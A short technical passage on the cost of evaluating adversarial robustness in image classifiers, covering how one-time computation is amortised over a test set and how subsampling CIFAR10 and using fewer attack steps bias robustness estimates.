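Computation done only once per network matters less when it is spread over a test set. A slope bound that takes 10,000F to compute adds that full amount when testing one image, but only F per image when testing 10,000.

Evaluators with limited hardware often reduce the work instead. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes tests on a quarter of the CIFAR10 test images with 40 attack steps instead of 100, which together cut the computation to about a tenth. Using 2,500 random images adds a standard error of about one percentage point if 60% of them resist the attack, and this error can make the network seem either more or less robust. Using fewer steps can only make it seem more robust because, as the paper acknowledges,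 the attack misses some borderline images.
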